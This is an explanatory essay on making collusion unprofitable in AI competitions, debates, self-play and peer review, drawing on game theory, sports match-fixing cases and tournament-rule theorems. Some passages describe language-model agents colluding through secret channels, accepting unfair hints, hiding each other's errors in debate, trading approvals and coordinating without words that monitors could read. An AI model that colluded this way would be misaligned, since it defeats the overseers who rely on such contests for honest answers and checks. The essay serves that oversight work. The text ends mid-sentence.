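# Designing Competitions, Debates and Self-Play for AI Agents So That Collusion Does Not Pay

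## What counts as collusion, and what would it mean for it never to pay?

Collusion is coordination within a group of competitors that benefits its members and defeats the purpose of the competition. Firms collude when they fix prices, and sports teams collude when they arrange a result. AI developers face a similar problem when they train and test models by having them compete. The models play games, argue opposite sides of a question or mark each other's work, and the developer relies on their rivalry to produce strong play, true answers or honest marks. If the models do better by working together against the developer, they stop competing, and the developer doesn't learn what the competition was meant to show.

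An organiser can watch for collusion and punish it, or can choose rules under which collusion gains nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the second approach "market design" and gives auctions as an example. In an open ascending auction, bidders can signal to each other and immediately punish a partner who breaks their agreement. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time, so the cartel is harder to hold together even if the organiser never detects it.

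Definitions of collusion differ in what they add to this core. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious agents on social media and shopping sites, requires the coordination to be secret. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) follows *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in defining collusion by payoffs. A group colludes when it changes its play so that its members end up better off and everyone else worse off. *Colosseum* (2026) measures the damage to the designer as the distance between the result the group brings about and the best result on the designer's own objective. The payoff definition is hard to apply when there are only two players, because if both collude, no other player is left to lose, even though the organiser clearly does. The definition above therefore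 refers to the purpose of the competition.

### Four formats

A format is the rules of a competition or evaluation, which determine who meets whom, what they see and how the organiser scores them. A player is any contestant, whether a person, a team or an AI agent. Four formats matter here.

In a *competition*, players play matches or a shared game, and the results decide a prize or a ranking. Zeng and Rudzicz had four language models play Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which only the next player may challenge a claim about the cards just played. Two players who show each other their hands and never challenge each other can bluff safely, while the other two still risk being challenged.

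In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. Designers hope each debater will point out the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed. If the debaters ignore each other's errors, the judge loses that help.

*Self-play* trains a model by having it play against itself or its earlier versions, so that its opponent improves as fast as it does. Go and chess programs became superhuman this way. But in a game where both sides can gain, a model that plays both sides may learn not to compete hard against itself.

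In *peer verification*, AI agents approve or reject each other's work, such as code that no human has time to read. The obvious abuse is for agents to trade approvals.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A player's payoff is the prize, score or training reward that the format gives it. Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to compete or hold back. The table shows their payoffs, with Row's first.

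| | Column competes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row competes** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Row holds back** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column competes, Row gets 0 by competing and −1 by holding back. If Column holds back, Row gets 2 by competing and 1 by holding back. Competing is therefore Row's best response either way. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game has exactly one, in which both players compete.

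The game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996). Textbooks usually present the equilibrium as a misfortune, since both players would be better off at 1, 1. The organiser of a competition prefers the equilibrium, because holding back to reach 1, 1 is collusion, and each player's incentive to defect discourages it.

The next table has different numbers. It comes from the Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), where the choices are war and peace.

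| | Column competes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row competes** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row holds back** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Competing is still an equilibrium, because a player who holds back alone falls from 2 to 0. But if both switch at once, each rises from 2 to 4, and neither wants to switch back, because a player who competes against someone holding back gets only 3. A change of strategy by several players at once is called a joint deviation, and the definition of equilibrium does not exclude it. Thomas Schelling, the economist who analysed this game, thought that rational players with no doubts about each other would end up at 4, 4, but that a little nervousness could prevent this. Some game theorists disagree that even players without doubts would end up there, but an organiser would be unwise to rely on nervousness to prevent collusion.

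### Three readings of the promise

A designer's promise that "collusion is never a best response" in some format can mean at least three very different things.

On the weakest reading, the requirement is that no single player gains by joining in, given what the others do. Both tables meet it when the others are competing. If one player has already begun to hold back, the other still does best to compete in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the second game it does best to hold back too. Proving that honest play is an equilibrium therefore shows that no player gains by colluding first, but a second player may still gain by joining. A designer should want competing to be the best response whatever the others do.

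A stronger reading covers coalitions, which are groups of players who choose their strategies together. A set of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise every member's payoff by changing its members' strategies while the other players keep theirs. The idea is the mathematician Robert Aumann's, and *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates it. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is also an ordinary one. Mutual competition is not a strong equilibrium in either table, because the pair can go from 0 to 1 each in the first and from 2 to 4 each in the second. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, since its only ordinary equilibrium is not a strong one.

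Moreno and Wooders regard this standard as too demanding. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma may agree to hold back, but either can then get 2 instead of 1 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement seems too weak to count against the format. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already proposed a weaker condition for players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. It considers only self-enforcing deviations. A deviation by a single player is always self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Mutual competition is coalition-proof in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the second table, where the players can move together to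 4, 4 and neither then wants to leave.

The suitable standard for an AI format depends on whether the players can make binding agreements. Strangers who meet once in an open tournament probably can't, but agents with the same owner may not need to, since the owner can choose for every agent.

With three or more players, two can also gain at the expense of a third. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each show heads or tails. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. Suppose players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails. Nobody can gain by switching alone, because if player 1 turns its coin over, player 2's coin still prevents a match. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to tails, each wins a penny instead of losing one. The payoffs add up to zero in every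 outcome, but this doesn't protect player 3. Moreno and Wooders show that no equilibrium in which the three choose independently is safe from this pair. In the only arrangement that resists every coalition, players 1 and 2 already coordinate, using a shared coin toss to decide whether both show heads or both show tails.

The most demanding reading allows for side payments, in which one colluder compensates another for a loss. Strong equilibrium rules out only deals in which every member of the coalition gains, so it ignores a deal in which one member gains a lot and another loses a little. Suppose that by throwing a match a player cuts its own chance of winning a tournament from 30% to 10% and raises its opponent's from 30% to 70%. The player has no reason to do this without compensation. But if the prize is worth 100, the player loses 20 on average and the opponent gains 40, so any payment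 between 20 and 40 leaves both better off. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) therefore considers the pair's joint chance of winning, which here rises from 60% to 80%. This measure applies whether the loser was bribed or is simply a teammate. Under every tournament rule that guarantees victory to an unbeaten player, some pair can sometimes raise its joint chance by fixing the match between them.

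A format that passes the test with side payments also passes the others, because if no coalition can raise its members' total, none can raise every member's share. A format can pass the other tests and still fail this one, as the thrown match shows. But the winner may not pay the promised bribe, so the side-payment test assumes that colluders trust each other or can enforce their deals. It is the cautious choice when the organiser cannot tell whether this is true.

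### What repetition changes

So far each game has lasted one round. If the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, collusion that would fail in a single round may hold.

The standard calculation appears in Ozdaglar (2010), in *Lecture 15*, from a course on game theory for engineers. Both players follow a "grim trigger": hold back until someone competes, and after that compete forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a player puts on a payoff one round away, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, one in the round after that δ², and so on. A player who keeps to the arrangement gets 1 in every round, worth

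1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who breaks the agreement gets 2 at once and 0 in every later round, for a total of 2. Keeping to it yields 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ ≥ 1/2. That total is 5 at δ = 0.8 but only about 1.4 at δ = 0.3, where players do better by cheating and the agreement fails. The threat to compete forever after a breach is credible because competing is the best response to a player who always competes.

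Collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, analyses *n* identical firms that share a market at a high price. A loyal firm earns 1/*n* of the profit in each period, while a firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once and then earns nothing, because a price war follows. Collusion holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could sustain a monopoly price but three could not. Unequal shares also make collusion harder. In a market of two firms, the one with the smaller share *s* stays loyal only if δ ≥ 1 − *s*, so a firm with a fifth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

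A known last round can prevent collusion, but not reliably. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma there is no future to protect, so both players compete. Nothing in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so both compete there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, the Nobel Prize paper describes later results in which a small uncertainty about the other side's payoffs sustains cooperation until the last couple of rounds. It also describes results in which a long but finite series supports collusion because the single round has more than one equilibrium, as in the second table above.

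The same paper lists conditions that make cooperation harder, including many players, infrequent meetings, a short horizon and delay in seeing what others did. An organiser can set all of these. The calculations show that a guarantee proved for one round no longer holds when the same players expect to meet again. They don't show that players *will* collude, since competing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach.

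### Throwing, fixing and tacit coordination

A player can lose on purpose without colluding with anyone. At the 2012 London Olympics, the organisers disqualified four badminton teams for throwing group-stage matches. Losing promised each team an easier path through the knockout rounds, whether or not its opponent cooperated. A monotone tournament rule removes this incentive because losing a match on purpose never improves a player's chance of winning the tournament. Schneider and colleagues note that every single-elimination bracket is monotone.

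Monotone rules do not stop two opponents from fixing the match between them. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany took an early lead against Austria, and that score would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria. The two sides barely contested the rest of the game. They gained as a pair, so a test that considers one team at a time would miss it.

Many spectators were sure the two teams had made an agreement, but nobody held a formal inquiry, and both teams could read the group standings for themselves. If neither said a word to the other, this was tacit collusion, which, as Ivaldi and colleagues define it, needs no communication. Software can collude tacitly too. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs that learned independently, by trial and error, came to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude and they had no way to communicate.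 Language models that collude may also leave little written evidence. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) examined one environment where collusion arose without instruction, and the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Forbidding players to talk, or reading what they write, is therefore a weak defence against tacit collusion, whereas changing the payoffs or how often the same players meet at least affects its cause.

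### What a payoff is for a trained model

All of this supposes players who want their payoffs. A firm wants profit, near enough. For an AI model the supposition needs more care.

In reinforcement learning, the payoff is a reward, a number that the training program computes from the model's behaviour and uses to adjust the model, making higher-reward behaviour more likely. This can work without the model representing the reward or having it as a goal. A debater rewarded for winning may come to pursue victory, the judge's approval, or something else that accompanied winning during training. Training can also produce collusion that no model intends, if models earn high reward when they compete less hard against each other.

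Once training is over, payoffs are even less reliable for predicting what a model will do. Zeng and Rudzicz offered models a secret advantage over the other players, either a private channel to a partner or a private strategic hint, and told them it was unfair. The experiment involved no training, so the points were only numbers in a prompt. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time when its instructions told it to maximise survival and points, but 14% of the time without that instruction, although the rules and scoring were the same. It always accepted the private channel, with or without the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer that mentioned unfairness but accepted the same hint 90% of the time when the wording was neutral.

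If collusion is proven never to pay, reward does not push the model towards colluding during training, provided that the proof covers the behaviour that training explores. After training, the proof constrains the model only to the extent that the model pursues what the format scores. The same limit applies in human sport, where Schneider and colleagues set aside players who throw matches for gambling profits, because no tournament design can remove a gain that comes from outside the tournament. Similarly, if two AI debaters both wanted the judge to believe a particular falsehood, the one that lost the debate would lose reward but still get what it wanted.

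## How have real tournaments been manipulated, and did changing the rules help?

Sport provides good evidence of how players respond to a flawed format, because the rules, standings and results are public and anyone can work out what each possible result was worth to each side before the match began. It is usually easier to show that a format rewarded collusion than that anyone colluded, because two teams that have agreed not to attack look much like two teams that are each afraid to attack.

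### West Germany and Austria, 1982

At the 1982 World Cup, the top two teams in each first-round group advanced. A win earned two points and a draw one, and goal difference separated teams with equal points. These were the standings before West Germany played Austria in the last match of their group:

| | Played | Points | Goals | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | 3–0 | +3 |
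| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 5–5 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | 5–3 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | 3–8 | −5 |

Algeria had played its last match the day before West Germany played Austria. A draw or an Austrian win would eliminate West Germany, and a heavy West German win would eliminate Austria. But Csató (2018) points out in *When neither team wants to win* that both would advance at Algeria's expense if West Germany won by one or two goals.

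After West Germany scored early, a second goal was worth almost nothing to it, while an Austrian equaliser would have eliminated it. Austria could have won the group by equalising, but it was going through anyway unless it conceded at least two more goals. Csató notes that neither side stood to lose anything by scoring again. Still, the rules gave the teams little reason to risk attacking, which could explain the passive play without any agreement between them. Algeria protested to FIFA, football's world governing body, without success.

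Football's remedy was to start the last two matches of a group at the same time. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (Csató, 2024) describes this as standard in major tournaments since the 1982 match. Algeria went into its last match that year, against Chile, with 2 points and a goal difference of −1. If Algeria had won by three goals or more, a 1–0 defeat would have eliminated Austria, so with simultaneous matches Austria could not have been sure that losing narrowly was safe.

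Playing the last matches simultaneously doesn't prevent collusion when one result is enough for both teams whatever happens in the other match. Suppose a win is worth three points, as it is now, and after two rounds two teams have 4 points and the other two have 1. If the leaders play each other, a draw takes both to 5, which neither of the other teams can reach. Csató and Gyimesi (2026) note in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* that Germany and the United States were in this position at the 2014 World Cup. Germany won 1–0, and both teams still advanced. Such matches are rare. They made up about 1.1% of the 64,000 last-round games that Csató and Gyimesi simulated under the World Cup rules used until 2022.

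A tie-breaking rule can create more opportunities for collusion. Before Denmark and Sweden met at the 2004 European Championship, they had 4 points each, Italy had 2 and Bulgaria none. If Denmark and Sweden drew and Italy beat Bulgaria, three teams would finish on 5. UEFA, the European governing body, ranked teams level on points by their results against each other. Those matches would all have been draws, so the goals scored in them would decide the ranking. Italy had scored one. A 2–2 draw would give Denmark two and Sweden three, so both would advance however many goals Italy scored against Bulgaria. A 1–1 draw would not have been safe for Denmark. The match finished 2–2, and Italy was eliminated despite beating Bulgaria. Both Scandinavian teams denied collusion. Csató observes that if overall goal difference had broken the tie, no draw would have guaranteed that both advanced.

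### Austria and Algeria, 2026

The 2026 World Cup had 48 teams in 12 groups of four. The top two in each group advanced, along with the eight best third-placed teams. Whether a team advanced could therefore depend on results in groups that had already finished.

Austria and Algeria met in Kansas City on 27 June, the last day of the World Cup group stage, with 3 points each. Iran, third in another group, had finished its matches the day before. *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw* (Skretta, 2026) reports that Iran would have advanced if either side had won.

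| Result | Austria | Algeria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria wins | through | out | through |
| Draw | through | through | out |
| Algeria wins | out | through | through |

The other match in their group kicked off at the same time, as the post-1982 rule requires, but it had no bearing on this table. Both teams already knew Iran's record, which was the one that mattered. To hide that kind of information, FIFA would have to hold the last 24 group matches simultaneously. Csató (2022), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, considers even four simultaneous matches commercially unrealistic.

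Everyone had noticed before the match that a draw would suit both Austria and Algeria, and both coaches were irritated when reporters asked about it. For an hour the teams played as if this didn't matter. Austria led twice and Algeria equalised twice, the second time in the 60th minute. Pardon (2026), in *Coupe du Monde 2026*, describes both teams as holding back after the water break that followed, with long passing sequences and no wish to attack. Spectators jeered and some left. In the third minute of stoppage time Riyad Mahrez scored for Algeria, a goal that would have eliminated Austria, but Sasa Kalajdzic equalised three minutes later. The 3–3 draw put both teams through and eliminated Iran.

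Geo News' *Austria draw with Algeria in World Cup thriller to progress* (2026) concludes that few could argue the teams had played for a draw. That seems right about the match as a whole, but less so about the half hour before Mahrez's goal. The strongest evidence against a firm agreement is the goal, which came in stoppage time and would have eliminated Austria had Algeria held on. Algeria was going through anyway, and by winning it would have finished second and faced Spain, the European champion, instead of Switzerland. The slow play before the goal is equally consistent with tacit coordination and with two tired teams that each feared conceding.

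FIFA later announced that its integrity task force had found no suspicious betting or sign of manipulation in any of the tournament's 104 matches, according to KosovaPress' *Akuzat për kurdisje të ndeshjeve në Botëror, FIFA lëshon deklaratë zyrtare*. But the Group of Copenhagen, an independent network, issued seven notices of potential betting irregularities across the tournament, as Jamaica Observer's *Watchdog raises World Cup match manipulation concerns; FIFA says tournament was clean* (2026) reports. Betting data can't settle whether Austria and Algeria eased off together, since teams can collude tacitly without anyone placing a bet.

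A version of this problem had already arisen at European football's 2017 under-21 championship, where the three group winners and the best runner-up reached the semi-finals. Slovakia had finished second in its group with a goal difference of +3. In the last group to finish, Italy then beat Germany 1–0. Both teams ended on 6 points, Italy with a goal difference of +1 and Germany with +4. UEFA ranked Italy first because it had won the match between them, so Germany became the group's runner-up and reached the semi-finals ahead of Slovakia. If UEFA had ranked the teams by overall goal difference, Germany would have been first and Slovakia would have gone through ahead of Italy. Slovakia's prime minister wrote to UEFA to demand an investigation and new rules.

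UEFA has fixed one such flaw. Its 2016 under-17 qualifiers compared runners-up across groups but ignored their matches against the bottom team. Greece and Iceland met in the last round with one point each. A win would not have helped either team, because the loser would have finished bottom and the match would not have counted. Either team could go through only if they drew with goals and France beat Austria in the other match. Austria would then finish bottom, and the match between Greece and Iceland would count. Csató calls this forced collusion. He shows that the problem disappears when every match counts, the rule UEFA chose for the 2020 competition. He also shows that discarding the match against the lowest-seeded team instead would have left Greece and Iceland with nothing to play for.

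### Badminton pairs who tried to lose, 2012

The badminton scandal at the London Olympics arose instead because the organisers had fixed in advance which group positions would meet in the knockout rounds. In the women's doubles, the top two pairs in each group reached the quarter-finals. China's top pair, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, played the South Koreans Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na after both pairs had qualified. China's other pair had unexpectedly finished second in its group, so Wang and Yu could meet them in the semi-final if they won, but not before the final if they lost. The Koreans didn't want to win either, and both pairs served into the net and hit easy shots out.

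Wang and Yu lost on purpose, which meant that the winner of another group would face them in the quarter-final. To avoid them, another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair also tried to lose to each other. The organisers expelled all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match".

Each pair wanted second place and only one could have it, so the opponents were not colluding. Thailand and Indonesia also both wanted second place when they played each other in a South-East Asian football championship in 1998. Both had already reached the semi-finals, and the group winner would have to travel to play Vietnam, the host. An Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal. FIFA fined both teams and banned the defender from international football for life.

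Punishment deals with players who are obviously trying to lose. Csató estimated how often teams would be tempted to lose on purpose to get an easier next opponent by simulating the 2022 World Cup a million times. The winner of each group played the runner-up of a partner group, and one of the two groups always finished its matches before the other. He counted an opportunity whenever the earlier group's winner was weaker than its runner-up and the leader of the later group could drop to second by conceding up to five extra goals. This happened about 26% of the time with a random schedule, and about 23% with the best match order and pairing of groups. The estimate assumes that teams care only about their next opponent and don't mind losing, so it doesn't measure how often teams would actually lose on purpose.

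Drawing opponents at random after the group stage works better, because a team that doesn't know its next opponent has no reason to prefer second place. After the London Olympics, the Badminton World Federation partly adopted this for the next Games, using a second draw to place the runners-up. The alternative is to let only group winners advance, which leaves many late matches with nothing at stake.

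### Sumo wrestlers on seven wins

In each sumo tournament, a wrestler in the top two divisions fights 15 bouts, and his record determines his rank, on which his pay and privileges depend. Duggan and Levitt studied about 32,000 bouts fought between 1989 and 2000 in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002). They found that an eighth win, which gives a wrestler a winning record, raises him about 11 places in the ranking, roughly four times the effect of an ordinary win.

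Suppose a sumo wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day. Winning rather than losing is worth about 11 ranking places to the first wrestler and about three to his opponent. If the opponent loses on purpose, the first wrestler gains about eight more places than the opponent gives up, so a side payment could leave both better off. If every win were worth the same number of places, the opponent would give up exactly as many as the first wrestler gained.

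The results suggest that wrestlers made such trades. If every wrestler had an even chance in every bout, just under 20% would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12% finished with seven and 26% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than their and their opponents' records would predict. According to Levitt and Dubner's *Freakonomics* (2005), wrestlers with seven wins beat opponents with eight about 80% of the time, though they would have been expected to win slightly under half.

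Duggan and Levitt tested whether wrestlers with more at stake won more often simply because they tried harder. When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won when he needed it lost more often than expected, and by the meeting after that the difference had gone. Extra effort would not explain those losses, which are consistent with repaying a favour. As the theory of repeated games predicts, the excess wins were also more frequent between wrestlers who met often, and they declined in the last year of a career, when a wrestler has little time left to repay or receive favours.

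The excess disappeared when the press was investigating match-fixing, so scrutiny helped while it lasted. In 2011 police found text messages in which wrestlers had arranged results, and the Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament but kept the eighth win as the threshold.

The evidence in these data comes from thousands of bouts with the same incentive, and no single bout proves anything. Nobody can have that much evidence about one football match.

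### Soviet draws in chess

From 1950 to 1962, the winner of the Candidates tournament played the world chess champion for the title. Each player in the tournament met every other several times, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Soviet players won all five tournaments. At the last one, in Curaçao in 1962, Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve games they played against each other and took the top three places. The American Bobby Fischer, who came fourth, publicly accused them of fixing the tournament.

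A draw between two Soviet players let them rest and avoid the risk of a loss, so they could save their effort for outsiders, who had to fight every game. It did not increase their combined score, since every game is worth exactly one point in total. Drawing was still worthwhile if the players, or the state that supported them, preferred any Soviet winner to a foreign one.

In *Did the Soviets Collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) compared chess games between Soviet players at international tournaments with games at Soviet championships, where the players had no foreign rivals. After adjusting for the players' strength, they found that the pattern of draws was consistent with collusion but not with honest competition. In their simulations of the five Candidates tournaments, the Soviets had about a 75% chance of winning all five if they agreed draws with each other, and about a 25% chance if they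 did not.

FIDE, the international chess federation, replaced the Candidates tournament with knockout matches starting in 1965. Two players in a knockout match can't agree to draw so that both finish ahead of a third, because only one of them advances. Boris Spassky, another Soviet player, won the first two cycles under the new rules, which suggests that the change removed the means of collusion without ending Soviet dominance. The earlier qualifying tournaments, in which every player still played every other, remained open to collusion.

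### What simulations say about the fixes

There are too few historical cases to compare formats, so researchers simulate tournaments. In the football studies, they use a statistical model to generate each match's score from the teams' ratings, then count how often the last round includes a match in which some result would send both teams through.

The size of the group matters most. FIFA first planned the 48-team World Cup with 16 groups of three, two of which would advance. One team would have finished before the other two met, as in 1982, and simultaneous matches are impossible with three teams. Guyon found in *Risk of Collusion* that forbidding draws, which FIFA considered, would not remove the risk. For example, if team A beats B 1–0 and loses to C 0–2, and B then beats C by one goal, all three have one win and B and C advance on goal difference. Of the possible fixed match orders, having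 the strongest team play the first two matches reduces the risk most, but the risk stays unacceptably high, according to Csató and Gyimesi's summary of Guyon's results. FIFA switched to groups of four in 2023.

The table lists figures that Csató quotes from earlier studies. The figures come from different models, and those for third-placed teams are for the last group to play, which has the most information.

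| Format | Last-round matches, by strength | Chance of a collusive opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, two advance | one match only | about 35% |
| Groups of four, two advance | any order | at most 1.8% |
| Groups of four, third place may advance | 1 v 2 and 3 v 4 | 2.8% |
| Groups of four, third place may advance | 1 v 3 and 2 v 4 | 6.8% |
| Groups of four, third place may advance | 1 v 4 and 2 v 3 | 9.5% |

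Changing the match order is a simple fix where third place counts, since the best order has less than a third of the collusion risk of the worst. Groups of three need something stronger. In a study by Stronka, which Csató and Gyimesi describe, earlier results determined who played next, and ties were broken by a lottery that favoured the team with the better goal difference. The expected number of matches open to collusion fell from 5.5 to 0.26 in a tournament of 16 groups. The lottery works because colluders can no longer be sure that a given score will be enough. But luck may eliminate a team with the better record, which organisers and fans may find harder to accept than an occasional suspicious draw.

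Tie-breaking rules can also undo the benefit of a good schedule. In a million simulations of each group at the 2024 European Championship, Csató found that ranking tied teams by the matches among themselves, instead of by overall goal difference, raised the chance of a collusive opportunity by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. This is because some of the matches among tied teams are already over, while overall goal difference can change until the final whistle. Match order changed this extra risk very little. The figure somewhat overstates the danger for that tournament. In the most common situation, a team with 6 points can lose to one with 3 by a margin that puts both in the top two, but both would almost certainly advance anyway because most third-placed teams also qualify. Csató acknowledges this and worries more about deals that secure second and third place, which had a chance of over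 4%.

He urged UEFA to adopt FIFA's rule. FIFA instead adopted UEFA's for 2026. Csató and Gyimesi have since estimated the effect of the whole 2026 reform with a broader measure, which covers matches where a convenient result is likely to be enough but not certain. For each team they compare two quantities:

gain from attacking = chance of advancing after a win − chance after a goalless draw

loss from attacking = chance after a goalless draw − chance after a defeat

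A match is called defensive if the loss exceeds the gain for both teams. Before Argentina played Poland in 2022, Argentina's gain was 28 percentage points and its loss was 72, while Poland's were 0 and 69. Argentina still won 2–0, and Poland also advanced. For both Austria and Algeria, the gain was 0 and the loss was 100, the most extreme values possible.

In their simulations, defensive matches rose from about 3% of last-round games under the old World Cup format to about 4.7% under the new one, or roughly one per tournament. The share of matches in which neither team had much at stake rose from under 20% to almost 40%, mainly because the 16 additional teams made the groups more uneven. But admitting third-placed teams also gave many teams near the bottom a reason to attack, and matches in which both sides should attack at least tripled. These results suggest that the reform made collusion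 somewhat more tempting but did not make the last round worse in every respect.

Some evidence suggests that teams act on these incentives. Csató and Gyimesi cite a 2026 study by Medina, which found that teams draw more often when both benefit from a draw than when only one side can benefit. Medina also found that the temptation is stronger in groups that finish later, and proposed a 48-team format in which no third-placed team advances.

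### What the cases have in common

In both the football and sumo cases, the payoff has a threshold. Qualifying in football or getting the eighth win in sumo is worth much more than any result beyond it, so a player who has crossed the threshold, or is sure to, loses little by giving something away. Chess also had a threshold, because only first place earned a title match, but the Soviet players benefited from it by saving effort, not by giving away points.

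These results also hurt competitors outside the match. Algeria, Italy and Iran were eliminated by matches they could not affect, and Fischer had to outscore three rivals who were not tiring each other out. In sumo, the harm is spread more thinly, across the wrestlers whom the beneficiary overtakes in the ranking.

Football teams that collude also need to know which result is enough. Simultaneous matches and random tie-breaks make this harder to know but don't change the result the teams need, so they fail when players can work out a safe result anyway. UEFA's fix to its under-17 rules and FIDE's move to knockout matches changed what results were worth, so they did not depend on keeping information from the players.

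## Can a tournament rule crown an unbeaten player and still make match-fixing pointless?

UEFA and FIDE each fixed a flaw in one competition. But a proof with only three players shows that no rule for picking a single tournament winner can leave colluders nothing to gain if a player who beats everyone else must win.

### The model

Suppose each of *n* players meets every other player once and no match ends in a draw. In the literature, a "tournament" is the complete list of results. Three players have three matches and eight possible tournaments, while ten players have 45 matches and about 35 trillion possible tournaments. A tournament rule uses these results to give each player a probability of winning the title. A deterministic rule always gives one player probability 1, while a random rule may choose the winner by drawing lots.

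In this model a player can deliberately lose a match it would have won, but it can win a match it would have lost only if its opponent agrees. Two colluders can therefore reverse the result of their own match, and a larger coalition can reverse any match among its members, but results against outsiders don't change. A rule's manipulability, for coalitions of a given size, is the most that any such coalition can add to its joint chance of winning in any possible tournament.

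Designers usually want a rule to be Condorcet-consistent, which means a player who has beaten all the others is certain to win. They also want it to be monotone, so that no player gains by losing on purpose.

A tournament rule can easily guarantee that an unbeaten player wins and that no player acting alone gains by losing on purpose. *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives two examples. One awards the title to the player with the most wins and breaks ties by alphabetical order. A player who loses on purpose has one win fewer and a rival has one more, so the loser can't overtake anyone. The other is an ordinary knockout bracket. The two requirements come into conflict when the rule must also deter two players from cooperating.

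### Three players in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nobody is unbeaten, but each player would be if one result changed. If A instead loses to B on purpose, B is unbeaten. In the same way, B can make C unbeaten, and C can make A unbeaten.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A deterministic rule still has to choose a winner. If it chooses C, A can throw its match to B, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must then choose B because B is now unbeaten. Whichever player the rule chooses, the other two can fix their match so that one of them wins instead. The same argument works with more players if A, B and C each beat everyone outside the cycle. Altman and colleagues concluded that with three or more players, no deterministic rule is both Condorcet-consistent and safe from match-fixing by pairs.

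Drawing lots reduces the gain but can't remove it. Altman and Kleinberg (2010), in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections*, extended the impossibility to random rules, and Schneider and colleagues worked out how much of the gain must remain. Let *p*A, *p*B and *p*C be the three players' chances of winning when they have beaten each other in a cycle. Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' joint chances add up to

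(*p*A + *p*B) + (*p*B + *p*C) + (*p*C + *p*A) = 2(*p*A + *p*B + *p*C) ≤ 2.

The three pairs' joint chances of winning add up to at most 2, so at least one pair has a joint chance of at most 2/3. If that pair reverses the result of its match, one of the two becomes unbeaten and is certain to win. This raises their joint chance to 1, a gain of at least 1/3.

With equal lots, each player has a 1/3 chance of winning, and every pair can gain exactly 1/3. Favouring one player lets the other two gain more. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, the two less favoured players start with a joint chance of 1/2 and can raise it to 1. The bound for pairs cannot be raised above 1/3, because a randomly drawn knockout never lets a pair gain more than that, however many players enter.

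Schneider and colleagues note that cycles like this occur at the highest levels of professional sport. They also point out that an Olympic gold medal can make a career, so even under the best possible rule, which leaves a gain of a third, the organiser may need a punishment of roughly that size to stop athletes from fixing a match.

### Dropping the guarantee

The theorem no longer applies if the organiser stops guaranteeing the title to an unbeaten player. Altman and colleagues replaced that guarantee with the weakest condition they could think of, that every player wins the title under at least one set of results. With exactly three players, even this condition is incompatible with safety from pairs. For every other number of players, they constructed a deterministic rule that meets the condition and is both monotone and safe from pairs.

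Under their rule for four players, player *a* wins the title if it beats both *b* and *c*. If *a* loses to just one of them, that player wins the title. If *a* loses to both, the title goes to *d*, whose own matches make no difference. So *b* can beat all three opponents and, if *a* also loses to *c*, still lose the title to *d*, who may have lost every match.

Altman and Kleinberg describe a more natural rule: pick two players at random and give the title to whichever of them won their match. A player's chance is then proportional to its number of wins:

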